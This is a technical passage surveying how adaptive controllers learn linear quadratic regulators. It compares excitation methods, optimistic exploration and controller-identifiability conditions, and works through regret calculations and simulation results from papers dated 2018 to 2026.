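On the first system, with H = 3 and γ = 0.1, the greedy algorithm did worse than the noisy one, despite its better theoretical rate. Its regret was large early on, which the paper attributes to its infrequent updates. The greedy algorithm keeps its guess for 500 episodes, while the noisy one corrects its guess after one.

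A calculation for the room, with γ near zero, supports this explanation. If the initial guess is a = b = 0.5, playing the corresponding gains for the first 500 episodes adds about 310 to the regret, and all later batches up to episode 10,000 add about 7 in total. The result therefore depends mainly on the length of the first batch, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of frequent updates. A greedy learner that updated after every episode would be a fairer comparison, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

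The first system also had a terminal cost equal to the ordinary state cost. In the room, that choice cuts the information about b by a factor of 28, so it may also have slowed the greedy learner.

In another experiment, the true γ was 0.1, but the learner used 0.05, 0.2 or 0. The regret was much worse, particularly with γ = 0, which ignores risk as Basei and colleagues do. In the three-step room, the gains for γ = 0 raise J by about 0.003 per episode when the true γ is 0.1. This loss is small, but it continues even after the learner has identified A and B exactly, because the error is in the objective.

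### The price of a long episode and a bad guess

The constants in both sets of theorems can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Basei and colleagues explain that the state itself may grow exponentially during an episode, and they leave the exact dependence to later work. For example, a learner that guesses the wrong sign of b might play a gain of +0.5 in the unit example. The closed-loop coefficient is then 1.5, which multiplies the state by about 3.4 in three steps and by about 3,300 in 20. Algorithms for endless runs usually require the designer to supply a stabilising gain at the start. Restarts remove this requirement because a bad gain acts for only H steps, but with long episodes it can still do extreme damage in the first batch.

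The bound of Xu and colleagues also grows because its proof multiplies the possible error in the Riccati solution by a fixed factor at each step back from the end of the episode. For the three-step room with γ near zero, this factor is above one million, and the regret bound contains a constant above 10²⁶. Each further step multiplies that constant by more than 10¹². The rough calculation for the same room gave 0.90 for three steps and growth in proportion to H for long episodes, so for a well-behaved system nearly all of the constant is an artefact of the proof. The regret did increase with H in the simulations.

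Both greedy theorems also require the initial guess to generate informative data. If the learner in the three-step room starts with b = 0, all its gains are zero, the inputs never vary, and the estimate of b stays at zero. The average cost per episode is then 6 instead of 4.1. A random guess is nonzero with probability one, but a guess close to zero is almost as bad. With a guess of a = 1 and b = 0.01, the gains are about −0.02, −0.01 and 0, and the first batch needs about 3,000 episodes to bring the standard error of b down to 1. The required length of the first batch depends on the unknown system as well as on the guess, so the designer can't calculate it beforehand.

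The risk-sensitive problem also has no matching lower bound, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work along with endless risk-sensitive runs and systems with noisy sensors. Their √N bound covers every case in which the condition fails, but some of these cases are easier. If a = 0, the condition fails because the data never determine b, yet the optimal input is zero for every value of b, so not knowing b does little harm. But with a terminal cost of 1.618x² in the ordinary room, the hidden direction changes the optimal gains. The argument behind Liu's lower bound seems to carry over to this case, with episodes taking the place of steps, so √N is probably the best possible rate.

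## Choosing the form of the excitation, 2018 to 2026

In one long run with A and B unknown, the learner has to accept extra regret to get excitation. In the unit example (a = b = q = r = σ² = 1), white noise, a sine wave and a deliberately wrong gain all add the same regret, 2.618 units per unit of information. The form of the excitation matters when there are several inputs or states, when the plant has dynamics missing from the model, and when the learner already knows part of the system.

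### White noise and shaped noise

Greedy control with white noise needs one Riccati solution per update, an initial stabilising gain and a scale for the variance. With the square-root schedule, it achieves the best possible growth rate of regret. But white noise spreads its power evenly over the inputs, regardless of how much regret each direction adds. A departure η from the optimal input adds η'(R + B'PB)η, which can vary a lot with the direction of η.

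In the room with a = 1 and two heaters, each with b = 1 and r = 1, noise that turns one heater up and the other down by the same amount doesn't change the temperature, and it adds 1 to the cost per unit of variance. Noise that moves both heaters together adds 3.73. If the learner knows neither a nor the two heater strengths, the calculation that gave the best noise level in the unit example gives a regret of about 2.63√T for the best white noise, and 2.15√T if the first kind of noise gets 3.7 times as much variance as the second. Over 10,000 steps, shaping the noise this way cuts regret from 263 to 215, or 18 per cent, but the learner has to base the shape on an estimate of P.

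### Sinusoids

Each sine wave excites two directions of the regressor, so the input needs enough distinct frequencies to excite all of them. For a stable plant with one input and 2n coefficients, n distinct frequencies suffice if a matrix that depends on the plant's response at those frequencies has full rank. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (Oveissi and Goel, 2026) simulates a plant with six coefficients. Two sine waves left a permanent parameter error, and adding white noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 removed it.

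Sine waves, however, let the designer keep the excitation below the frequencies, usually high, where a real plant has dynamics that the model leaves out. White noise excites those dynamics, and their response acts like a disturbance that depends on the state. For this reason, Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, explore with a sum of at least (n + m)/2 sinusoids, which means at least three for the pole on a cart. The amplitude in epoch k is proportional to 1/√(k + 1). Since the epochs lengthen roughly in proportion to k, the power falls like 1/√t, as in the square-root schedule, and the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, with high probability.

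Fisher and Annaswamy's controller also keeps the state bounded without any excitation, even if its parameter estimates never converge, so the engineer can switch the excitation off at any time. Like minimum variance control and pole placement, the controller aims for a fixed target. The target is a stable closed loop, called the reference model, that stays the same throughout an epoch. At each step, the controller corrects its estimate in proportion to the latest prediction error and chooses the input that would reach the target if the estimate were right.

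At the end of each epoch, the learner replaces the target with the closed loop that is optimal for its current estimate. Without excitation, a wrong estimate can lead to a stable but suboptimal target that remains consistent with the data. The method thus needs sinusoids for optimality but not for stability. Their amplitude can't fall until the epoch ends, which happens only after its data have added a set amount of information in every direction.

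The designer has to know a bounded set that contains the unknown parameters and a stable reference model that differs from the plant only in ways that the inputs could cancel. If the unknowns include the strength of each actuator, the designer must also know the sign of each strength. Knowing the reference model reduces the number of unknown parameters from n(n + m) to m(n + m). For the pole on a cart, this is a reduction from 20 to 5, and only one combination of the 5 cannot be identified under feedback. The method needs little computation, with a recursive least-squares update and a projection at each step and one Riccati solution per epoch.

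Fisher and Annaswamy ran 1,000 simulations of a slightly unstable system and gave the competing methods the same prior knowledge. When the initial gain was stabilising, their method did as well as greedy control with noise. When it wasn't, the other methods eventually stabilised the system but incurred a large initial cost, which their method avoided. All the methods explored with Gaussian noise, so the results support the stable inner loop but don't show how sinusoids compare with noise.

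### Excitation that fades with the remaining uncertainty

Older schemes decided when to reduce excitation by watching the prediction error, but a self-confirming model such as a = 0.770, b = 0.5 passes that test. Their designers therefore always kept a small amount of excitation on, which adds regret at every step.

Oveissi and Goel tie the amplitude s(t) to the uncertainty of the estimate instead:

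s(t) = s(0) × (p(t)/p(0))^β,

where p(t) is the largest eigenvalue of the inverse information matrix (plus a small initial term) and measures the uncertainty in the least excited direction. Recursive least squares already keeps track of this matrix. If p stopped falling at some positive value, the amplitude would stay positive too, and constant noise would drive p down further. So p can't stop short of zero.

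They prove that if 0 < β < 1, then with probability one s and p both go to zero, the estimates converge to the true parameters, and s vanishes more slowly than p. Only the last claim needs β < 1, since the convergence argument works for every positive β.

The paper leaves the exact decay rates to future work, but a short calculation suggests them. The information in the worst direction grows by about s² per step, and p is the inverse of that information, so the information grows like t^(1/(1+2β)). The table also shows the regret a greedy LQR learner would have if it used the rule, ignoring logarithmic factors.

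| β | Noise variance s² | Uncertainty p | Regret in LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | t^(−0.17) | t^(−0.83) | T^0.83 |
| 0.5 | t^(−0.50) | t^(−0.50) | T^0.50 |
| 0.9 | t^(−0.64) | t^(−0.36) | T^0.64 |
| 1.8 | t^(−0.78) | t^(−0.22) | T^0.78 |

With β = 0.5, the noise follows the square-root schedule, except that it falls faster if ordinary operation happens to be informative. In simulations with β from 0 to 1.8, the uncertainty fell more slowly for larger β, as the calculation predicts. The theorem covers a stable plant without process noise, with exploration noise added to an input that the designer fixed in advance, so it does not apply to greedy feedback.

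### Inputs aimed at the uncertain directions

White noise may put much of its power into directions that are already well estimated. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, asked how many steps a designed input can save. Their learner has a finite list of candidate models and a limit on input power, and must identify the true model with probability 1 − δ in as few steps as possible.

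If the true model and a candidate differ by (ΔA, ΔB), a step with state x and input u separates them by the squared length of ΔA x + ΔB u, measured relative to the noise. Summed over the run, the expected separation is a quadratic function of the whole input sequence, with some matrix W, plus a term from process noise that doesn't depend on the input. This total must be at least 2 log(1/(2.4δ)), or 4.2 for δ = 0.05. The best input puts all its power into the direction of W's largest eigenvalue, whereas white noise achieves only the average eigenvalue. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the average therefore limits how much input design can gain over white noise against a single rival model. With several rivals, the input has to separate the true model from all of them at once.

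In their example, one state component feeds into another with a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2. One input drives the relevant component, and d other inputs drive parts of the system that the learner already knows. White noise puts only 1/(d + 1) of its power into the useful input, so the ratio is d + 1. The practical saving also depends on the process noise. For d = 9, input power 1 and process noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower bound is about 5 steps for the designed input and 40 for white noise. If the standard deviation is 1, the process noise itself excites the relevant component, and the bounds are about 210 and 390 steps.

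The choice of frequency can matter as much as the choice of input. In a scalar plant with a = 0.9 and known b = 1, a constant input of 1 drives the state to 10, so the squared state is 100. White noise of the same power gives a mean squared state of 5.3, so the constant input is about 19 times as informative about a.

Designed inputs help most when prior knowledge confines the uncertainty to a few directions. When the candidates differ in no particular pattern, the eigenvalues of W are similar to one another and white noise is already close to the best input.

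The same reasoning leads to a weaker notion of persistent excitation than the usual one, which requires the regressor to vary in all n + m directions. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues require only that, for every false candidate, the average squared length of ΔA x + ΔB u stays above a positive constant. In the example, a signal on a single input is enough, however large d is. Lee, Rantzer and Matni use a similar condition for models built from a known basis. A self-confirming model violates both conditions, because ΔA x + ΔB u is zero at every step.

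The best input depends on the unknown true system, so the algorithm works in epochs. In each epoch it draws a candidate at random, favouring those that fit the data well, and computes the input that would best separate that candidate from the others if the candidate were the true system. It can also mix in white noise. It stops when one candidate fits the data better than all others by a fixed margin. As δ goes to zero, the number of steps matches the lower bound up to constants. But the optimisation in each epoch is non-convex and may be hard when the list of candidates is long.

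In 100 simulated runs of 75 steps with four structured candidates, the designed input identified the true system much faster than white noise did. A design from Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020) that aims at all directions equally fell in between, even though it used the true system to compute its input. With 20 random alternatives instead of the structured candidates, the designed input's advantage over white noise was much smaller. Treating the drawn candidate as the truth, without added noise, worked best in both cases.

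A designer who accepts noise as the form of excitation gets an easier optimisation. Ito and Proutiere (2026), in *Optimal Centered Active Excitation in Linear System Identification*, assume that B is known and A is stable but unknown, and consider inputs with mean zero given the past. For such inputs, the expected information depends only on the covariance U of the noise. The best constant U maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the state covariance P, where

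P = APA' + I + BUB',

subject to a limit on the total noise power. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves, and its size doesn't grow with the length of the run.

For example, take two rooms that keep 90 and 50 per cent of their deviation at each step, with process noise of variance 0.01 and a total input power of 1. An even split of the power gives state variances of 2.68 and 0.68. The best design gives the first room 0.20 and the second 0.80, which makes both variances 1.09 and reduces the number of steps needed for a given accuracy by about 37 per cent.

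Since A is unknown, the learner first uses white noise for t₀ steps and then solves the program for its estimate of A. A longer first phase improves the design but leaves less time to use it, and the best t₀ is of order t^(2/3) for a run of t steps. For high accuracy, the total number of steps matches, up to constants, the lower bound that holds for all mean-zero inputs. The proof resets the state to zero after the first phase.

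Ito and Proutiere also simulated a system with four strongly coupled states, without the reset. The first phase took 850 of 25,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the error approached that of a design based on the true A, and by the end the two errors were close over 300 trials.

The optimality claim doesn't cover constant inputs or sinusoids, which can be far more informative for slow plants. The method is also useful to an engineer who wants an accurate model. Cassel and colleagues showed that for LQR with known B, least squares learns A under greedy control without added noise.

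### Noisy sensors and zero information

For control, the learner only needs accuracy in parameters that affect the controller. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, make this precise for plants whose sensors are noisy. The learner records N runs under an exploration policy and then commits to one controller. For large N, the worst expected excess cost near the true system is at least

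trace(H F⁻¹) / (4N),

where H measures how strongly errors in the parameters raise the cost, and F is the Fisher information from one run. Maximum likelihood followed by greedy control achieves twice this value in the limit, so the remaining way to improve is to choose a better exploration policy.

Lee and colleagues show that, in the special case in which the sensors become exact, the optimal gain K provides no information about its invisible directions (ΔA, ΔB), and neither does any other fixed gain K₁ with ΔB(K₁ − K) = 0. In the room with two heaters, suppose that only the first heater's strength is in doubt, along with the value of a that compensates for it. Changing the second heater's gain then reveals nothing about either. White noise on the first heater does provide information, because it reaches the next state through ΔB without a matching change in ΔA x.

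With noisy sensors, the information can be positive but tiny. Lee and colleagues consider a system with two state variables, one unknown coefficient and a sensor that reads x₁ + s x₂. For large s, the sensitivity H is about 86s, and the information per step under the optimal controller is about 18.6/s². The optimal controller's cost is about 28 per step. For s = 100, the table gives the minimum number of steps, according to the lower bound, before the excess cost can fall to 1 per cent of the optimal cost.

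| Standard deviation of added noise | Information per step | Steps required | Minimum added cost per step during exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00186 | 4,100,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00204 | 3,800,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0194 | 400,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 4,400 | 10,000 |

Weak noise hardly helps in this system, and strong noise is only practical in a separate experiment where control cost doesn't matter.

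### Optimism

Optimism, a descendant of the cost-biased estimate, finds the directions that matter without a separate design. *Explore More and Improve Regret in Linear Quadratic Regulators* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard form. The learner builds a confidence set of all models that fit the data well enough, picks the one with the lowest optimal cost, up to a small tolerance, and plays that model's best gain. It updates when the determinant of the information matrix has doubled.

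In the unit example, suppose that data from the gain −0.618 have fixed the closed loop at 0.382 but leave b anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. All models that fit have the same cost, 1.618, at this gain. Except for a = b = 1, each has a better gain and so a lower optimal cost. The optimistic learner picks the model with the lowest optimal cost, a = 0.691 and b = 0.5, for which the optimal gain is −0.382 and the cost is 1.528. With this gain, the model's closed loop is 0.5, but the real one is 0.618. The gap exceeds two standard errors after about 180 steps, at a regret of about 42, and the learner can then rule the model out.

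Choosing the gain optimistically gives the √T rate without a schedule for the excitation. If the confidence interval for b has width d, the optimistic gain differs from the best gain by an amount proportional to d, so each step adds information in proportion to d². Since d² is inversely proportional to the information gathered so far, the information grows like √T, and so does the regret.

Optimism also helps the learner that knows a = 1 but starts with an estimate of zero for the second heater. If the confidence set includes a strength of 1, the optimistic learner tries the heater, because a heater of that strength would lower the cost.

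Finding the model with the lowest optimal cost in the confidence set is a non-convex problem, however. Optimism can also be dangerous early on, because the gain chosen while the set is still large may fail to stabilise the plant, and the state can then grow very large. The 2011 regret bound for this approach therefore contains the factor (n + m)^(n+m), which is 3,125 for the pole on a cart. Lale and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the optimistic input during a short initial phase, until the estimate is good enough to guarantee stability. This reduces the factor to a polynomial in n and m and requires no stabilising gain at the start. Faradonbeh and colleagues proved near-√T regret for optimism when the plant is only stabilisable and the process noise has heavy tails.

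Later work made the computation easier. In 2019, Cohen, Koren and Mansour replaced the search with a semidefinite program. Their regret bound is polynomial in the dimension, but Fisher and Annaswamy note that the exponent of n could be as high as 16, which gives a factor of about four billion for the cart. *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2020) treats the model error as an extra input that the learner may choose within a limit. The solution may not correspond to any model in the confidence set, but its predicted cost is still below the true optimum. The regret guarantee also still holds, though the initial estimate has to be somewhat more accurate.

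*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (Bartos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search in most cases. It keeps the least-squares estimate and subtracts a multiple of the inverse information matrix V⁻¹ from the cost weights. This lowers the cost of states and inputs in poorly explored directions, and the problem usually remains an ordinary LQR problem with one Riccati solution. If the multiple is large enough, then with high probability the modified cost of every gain near the optimum is at most its real cost, so the method is optimistic.

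In the unit example, suppose that past data came mostly from a gain k₁ and the greedy gain is now k₂. The reward is then close to ε(u − k₁x)² for some ε, and the new gain is approximately

k₂ + (k₂ − k₁) × ε / (2.618 − ε).

The reward moves the gain away from those the learner has already tried. With k₁ = −0.60, k₂ = −0.64 and ε = 0.5, the learner plays a gain of about −0.649. As ε approaches 2.618, the formula gives ever larger gains. Bartos and colleagues therefore cap the reward and, when the cap takes effect, solve a semidefinite program instead.

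Their comparison table lists the computation per update for each method and the accuracy that each theorem requires of the initial estimate. The last column sets all constants to one. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible model and applies the gain that is optimal for that model.

| Method | Work per update | Added noise | Initial error allowed for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy control with noise | Riccati equation | yes | independent of T |
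| Optimism by semidefinite program | semidefinite program | no | 0.001 |
| Optimism by Lagrangian relaxation | iterative search | no | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | Riccati equation | yes, for the general theorem | independent of T |
| Optimism by added reward | usually a Riccati equation | no | independent of T |

The added reward gives regret of order √T up to logarithms, with high probability. The designer has to know a small enough set of models that contains the true one, and the greedy gain for the set's centre must stabilise the real plant. The theoretical size of the reward depends on unknown constants, so in experiments Bartos and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation, and they also tuned the competing methods.

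The experiments simulated the pitch control of an aircraft and an unmanned aerial vehicle, with 40 noise samples and 200 steps each. The added-reward method had the lowest median regret in both, although all five methods were comparable. It updated its controller about ten times faster than the two other optimistic methods and never needed the fallback program. Runs of 200 steps are too short to compare how fast regret grows, so the experiments mainly support the claim about computing time.

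## Identifying the controller instead of the system, 2026

Designed inputs and optimism both aim the excitation at parameters that affect the cost. Feedback can prevent the learner from estimating some of these parameters from its data, depending on the plant, the cost and what the learner already knows. This does not happen in minimum variance control of a single state, but it almost always happens in LQR with unknown A and B. For structured problems between these cases, Lee and colleagues, studying slightly wrong models, required the optimal gain to excite every unknown parameter for greedy control to work without added noise. In September 2026, Liu introduced a weaker condition, controller identifiability, which covers only the parameters that affect the optimal gain.

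### The condition

Let A and B each be the sum of a known fixed matrix and a linear function of a vector θ of unknown parameters. The choice of these functions reflects prior knowledge. For example, if the learner knows B, only A varies with θ. A small change in θ changes the matrices by some (ΔA, ΔB), which is invisible under the optimal gain K if ΔA + ΔB K = 0. Controller identifiability holds at θ if every invisible change leaves the optimal gain unchanged to first order.

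The condition refers to the optimal gain, even though the learner doesn't know it, because a learner with low regret must eventually use a gain close to it. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* uses the same idea, that the data from any controller that becomes optimal must come to resemble the optimal controller's data.

For a given model, the condition can be checked with linear algebra. Abeille and Lazaric's formula gives the change in the optimal gain along an invisible direction (ΔA, ΔB) as an invertible matrix times ΔB'PF, where F = A + BK is the closed-loop matrix. The condition therefore requires ΔB'PF = 0 for every invisible direction. In the unit example, ΔB'PF = 1 × 1.618 × 0.382 = 0.618, so the condition fails.

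A first-order condition might seem too weak, since the gain could still drift at second order. Liu proves that it can't. Two equations define the optimal controller:

P = Q + K'RK + F'PF and RK + B'PF = 0.

An invisible change does not alter F, so the first equation still holds. If ΔB'PF = 0, the second equation also still holds after adding any multiple of ΔB to B. P and K therefore solve the equations for the changed system too, so nearby systems that look the same under K have exactly the same controller K.

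### Three rates near a known model

Liu's main theorem assumes that the input penalty R is positive definite and that the learner is given a nominal model and told that the true parameters lie within εT^(−1/4) of it. The theorem gives the lowest worst-case expected regret over all systems in this ball.

A learner that never updates the nominal gain already does fairly well here. Its gain is off by an amount of order T^(−1/4), the loss per step is of order T^(−1/2), and the regret is of order √T. The theorem determines when learning improves on this:

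- If the optimal gain doesn't vary to first order in any direction, regret stays bounded. The nominal gain is then off by only about T^(−1/2), which adds up to a constant over T steps.
- If the gain does vary and controller identifiability holds at the nominal model, regret grows like log T.
- If controller identifiability fails there, regret grows like √T, so no learner improves on the nominal gain by more than a constant factor.

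The upper bounds hold for any independent noise with mean zero and a finite, positive definite covariance. When the learner knows A, the theorem settles a question that Ziemann and Sandberg left open in 2021 by showing that, near a known model, logarithmic regret is possible whenever the optimal policy isn't uninformative.

### Two invisible changes to one plant

Liu illustrates the condition with two states and one input:

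x₁(t+1) = 0.6 x₁(t) + u(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = w₂(t)

The state penalties are 0.82 and 1, and the input penalty is 1, which makes P the identity matrix. The optimal input is u = −0.3x₁, and the closed loop is diag(0.3, 0).

One possible change lets both the input and the first state leak into the second:

x₂(t+1) = s (0.3 x₁(t) + u(t)) + w₂(t).

With u = −0.3x₁ the bracket is zero, so the data contain no information about s. The leak adds s²(0.3x₁ + u)² to the expected cost. This term is zero at the old optimum and positive elsewhere, and x₂ has no effect on later states, so the gain −0.3 stays optimal for every s.

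Another change affects the first state's own equation:

x₁(t+1) = (0.6 + 0.3s) x₁(t) + (1 + s) u(t) + w₁(t).

The closed loop is again 0.3 for every s under u = −0.3x₁. But the input is now stronger, and the optimal gain changes by −0.15 per unit of s. The optimal gain is −0.324 at s = 0.2.

| Change | Closed loop at gain −0.3 | Optimal gain at s = 0.2 | Regret near s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into x₂ | unchanged | −0.300 | bounded |
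| Stronger input on x₁ | unchanged | −0.324 | order √T |

Liu simulated the stronger input with s = T^(−1/4) and noise variance 0.2, keeping the nominal gain throughout. Over horizons from 512 to 16,384 steps, the average loss grew linearly with √T. The loss is small, about 0.0099√T by the quadratic formula, or 1.3 after 16,384 steps.

### Estimating only the visible part

Neither change on its own gives the logarithmic case. Liu obtains it by combining the leak, whose size is now ν, with a visible change μ that adds μ to the coefficient 0.6 and also lets 0.5μx₁ into the second state. The second state then follows

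x₂(t+1) = 0.5μ x₁(t) + ν (0.3 x₁(t) + u(t)) + w₂(t).

The optimal gain changes by about −0.6 per unit of μ, so the learner has to estimate μ. The leak ν affects the optimal gain only when μ isn't zero. It then shifts the gain by about −μν/4, because the input can use the leak to cancel part of 0.5μx₁. If both parameters are of order T^(−1/4), ignoring ν causes a gain error of order T^(−1/2), which adds only a constant to the regret.

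Liu's algorithm uses this by splitting the unknown parameter vector into parts that are visible and invisible under the nominal gain, and estimating only the visible part.

1. The learner starts with the nominal gain. It works in epochs of doubling length, keeps the gain fixed within each epoch and adds no noise.
2. At the end of an epoch it regresses x(t+1) on x(t) alone. This estimates the closed-loop matrix under the gain in use. The input isn't a regressor, so the singular information matrix of greedy control never arises.
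3. It subtracts the closed loop that the nominal model would have under the same gain, and finds the visible parameter change that best explains the difference.
4. It limits the estimated change to a ball whose radius shrinks like N^(−1/4), where N is the length of the epoch.
5. It plays the gain that is optimal for the nominal model plus the estimated visible change, and treats the invisible part as zero.

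When the gain in use differs from the nominal one, the invisible part of the change affects the closed loop and biases the regression. The ball keeps the gain near the nominal one, so this bias stays small. Since N never exceeds T, the ball always contains the true visible change, and the learner doesn't need to know T.

Let r = εT^(−1/4) be the radius of uncertainty. After an epoch of N steps, the mean squared gain error is at most a constant times

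1/N + r²/√N + r⁴.

The terms come from noise, bias in the regression and leaving out the invisible part. The next epoch lasts 2N steps, so the terms add regret of order 1, r²√N and r⁴N. Summed over all epochs, the first gives log T. The other two stay bounded because r²√T and r⁴T are constants.

In simulations of the two-parameter family, the average loss grew linearly with log T. At 16,384 steps, the error in the full parameter vector levelled off near 0.053, the size of ν, which the algorithm never estimates. The errors in μ and in the gain kept shrinking.

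The same analysis covers other sizes of uncertainty. The table sets all constants to one and takes T = 1,000,000.

| Radius of uncertainty | Nominal gain throughout | Learning, condition holds (upper bound) | Any method, condition fails (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 109 | 1,000 |

The 109 in the last row is mostly the r⁴T term, which is the regret from ignoring the invisible part. This term grows linearly in T for a fixed radius r. If no invisible changes exist, it disappears, and Liu gets logarithmic regret over a small ball of fixed size.

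### Why an invertible A demands every parameter

With R positive definite, the optimality condition gives K = −R⁻¹B'PF. Substituting this into A = F − BK gives

A = (I + BR⁻¹B'P) F.

The matrix in brackets is always invertible, so F is invertible exactly when A is. In the scalar case, a = f(1 + b²p/r), so f is zero only if a is.

If F is invertible, ΔB'PF = 0 forces ΔB = 0, and invisibility then forces ΔA = 0. Controller identifiability therefore allows no invisible change, so data collected under the optimal gain must identify every unknown parameter. This agrees with Polderman's theorem, which also requires A to be invertible. In general, at most m(n − rank A) independent invisible changes can be harmless. Liu's two-state plant has n = 2, m = 1 and rank A = 1, so it allows one, which is the leak.

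This restricts the new condition considerably. Sampling an ordinary continuous-time linear plant always gives an invertible A, because a matrix exponential is always invertible. A singular A typically comes from a delay or from a state with no memory. In Liu's example, a second input acts only on a memoryless state, y(t+1) = b u₂(t) + w(t). The best u₂ is zero whatever b is, so the learner can ignore b. For most other plants with a cost on every input, the learner still needs prior knowledge that rules out all the invisible changes.

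### Inputs that cost nothing

Vignola and colleagues noticed that this strictness comes from the input penalty. In November 2026 they extended the condition to costs that leave some or all inputs free, and restated it in terms of the curvature of the cost. Let I be the Fisher information per step under the optimal gain, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the real cost of the greedy gain with respect to the estimate. An estimation error h adds about h'Hh/2 to the average cost. The error is invisible if Ih = 0 and harmless if Hh = 0. Controller identifiability means that every invisible error is harmless. When R is positive definite, this agrees with Liu's definition.

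In the unit example, the error (0.618, 1) has zero information and a curvature of 0.342. If r = 0, the problem becomes minimum variance control, and the curvature along invisible errors is zero. The condition fails for r > 0 and holds at r = 0, but the harm shrinks gradually as r falls. The table keeps a = b = q = σ² = 1 and estimates the best exploration noise with the earlier rough calculation.

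| Input penalty r | Optimal gain | Closed loop | Cost per step of an error d in b | Regret from noise and errors in b, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.618 | 0.382 | 0.171 d² | 1,890 |
| 0.1 | −0.916 | 0.084 | 0.0071 d² | 260 |
| 0.01 | −0.990 | 0.0098 | 0.000096 d² | 28 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For r = 0.01 the regret still eventually grows like √T, but after a million steps the √T part is only about twice the regret of about 14 that minimum variance control incurs while learning its gain. A problem with a small input penalty is therefore close to the favourable case, even though it belongs to the other class in the theorem.

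With several inputs, Vignola and colleagues count how many independent invisible changes can be harmless. The limit rises from m(n − rank A) to

m (n − rank A + dim ker R),

where dim ker R is the number of independent free input directions. A free input lets the controller cancel part of the predicted state completely, so the closed loop loses rank and more choices of ΔB satisfy ΔB'PF = 0. For a pole on a cart with an invertible A, the limit is 0 if force is costly and 1 if it is free. The theory requires every free input to affect the state, since otherwise the best gain would not be unique. It also requires a positive definite Q.

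### Greedy control with log² T regret

Vignola and colleagues prove that a greedy learner has expected regret of at most C log²(5T) at any system where the condition holds. Their algorithm adapts the one for known A in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*. Both algorithms start with a noisy warm-up under a stabilising gain K₀, then make greedy updates without noise, and can fall back permanently to K₀. The new one fits only models in the learner's family, re-estimates at regular intervals instead of in ever longer phases, and also falls back when the estimated model has no proper Riccati solution.

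Unlike Liu's learner, this one keeps the invisible parameters in its estimate. It estimates them during the warm-up, and those estimates may hardly improve afterwards. The proof shows why this does little harm.

1. The warm-up reaches a fixed accuracy that doesn't depend on T, with a failure probability of about 1/T². This takes a number of steps of order log T and adds regret of the same order.

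2. The information matrix V never shrinks. A confidence bound keeps the error, weighted by V, below a multiple of log T, while the warm-up has already made V at least a multiple of log T in every direction. The estimate therefore stays within the fixed accuracy, and the greedy gains keep the plant stable.

3. Near the true system, the gain error is at most a constant times the error in the predicted closed loop under the gain in use. To prove this, split the parameter error into an invisible part and a part perpendicular to it. Moving along the invisible part leaves the optimal gain exactly where it was, so only the perpendicular part changes the gain, and that part changes the closed loop. This step is the only one that needs controller identifiability.

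4. The loss in each full interval is therefore at most a constant times the sum of squared prediction errors. Each of these is at most a multiple of log T times z'V⁻¹z, where z stacks the state and input. The determinant argument behind the Lai–Wei condition bounds the sum of z'V⁻¹z by another multiple of log T. The product is of order log² T.

5. The fallback to K₀ keeps the expected cost of failures bounded, as it did in the earlier algorithm.

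Earlier versions of this argument divided by the smallest eigenvalue of R, which is zero when an input is unpenalized, so the new proof uses R + B'PB instead. The second logarithm may be an artefact of the proof, since Jedra and Proutiere removed a similar one when either A or B is known.

The constants are too large for practical use. Even for one state and one input, with a and b bounded by one, the formula requires a warm-up of at least 15 million times log(5T) steps. For a run of 700,000 steps, the warm-up would be more than 200 million steps.

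### Knowing where the input acts

With R = 0 and A fully unknown, Vignola and colleagues show that it is sufficient to know the range of B, meaning the set of directions in which inputs can push the state, even if the strengths are unknown. If the learner's candidate matrices all have this range, every ΔB can be written as BG for some matrix G. Optimality with R = 0 means B'PF = 0, so ΔB'PF = G'B'PF = 0, and every invisible change is harmless. There are m² of them, the most that the count above allows for an invertible A.

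With one state and one input, any nonzero b has the same range, so the learner needs no prior knowledge, as in the scalar minimum variance argument. If B is square and invertible, its range is the whole space and the condition again holds automatically. This case includes a regression problem that Lai studied in 1986. The new cases are plants with fewer inputs than states. However, if A and B together have full row rank, controller identifiability fails whenever the learner's family contains matrices with a different range.

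In the linearised pole on a cart that Vignola and colleagues use,

B = (h g/M) × (0, 0, 1, 1/ℓ)',

where h is the sampling interval, g the strength of the actuator, M the mass of the cart and ℓ the length of the pole. A ruler is enough to find the range of B, because it depends only on ℓ. Finding B itself would also require the factor h g/M.

They simulated two learners on this plant with no input penalty. The first knew the range of B and estimated only its scale factor, while the second estimated the last two entries of B separately. Each learner ran with 100 random seeds for 700,000 steps, nearly ten hours of balancing at 0.05 seconds per step. The first learner's average regret was consistent with a power of log T, and the second's grew visibly faster. The difference comes from the second learner's additional unknown number, which leaves it with two invisible changes when the theory allows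 only one harmless one here.

The simulations used a warm-up of 2,000 steps instead of the theoretical one. Their thresholds were chosen by trial, and no run reached them. The simulations didn't include a learner that keeps adding noise, so they don't show how much exploration would have reduced the second learner's loss. The plant was also exactly linear, and the pole length was exactly right.

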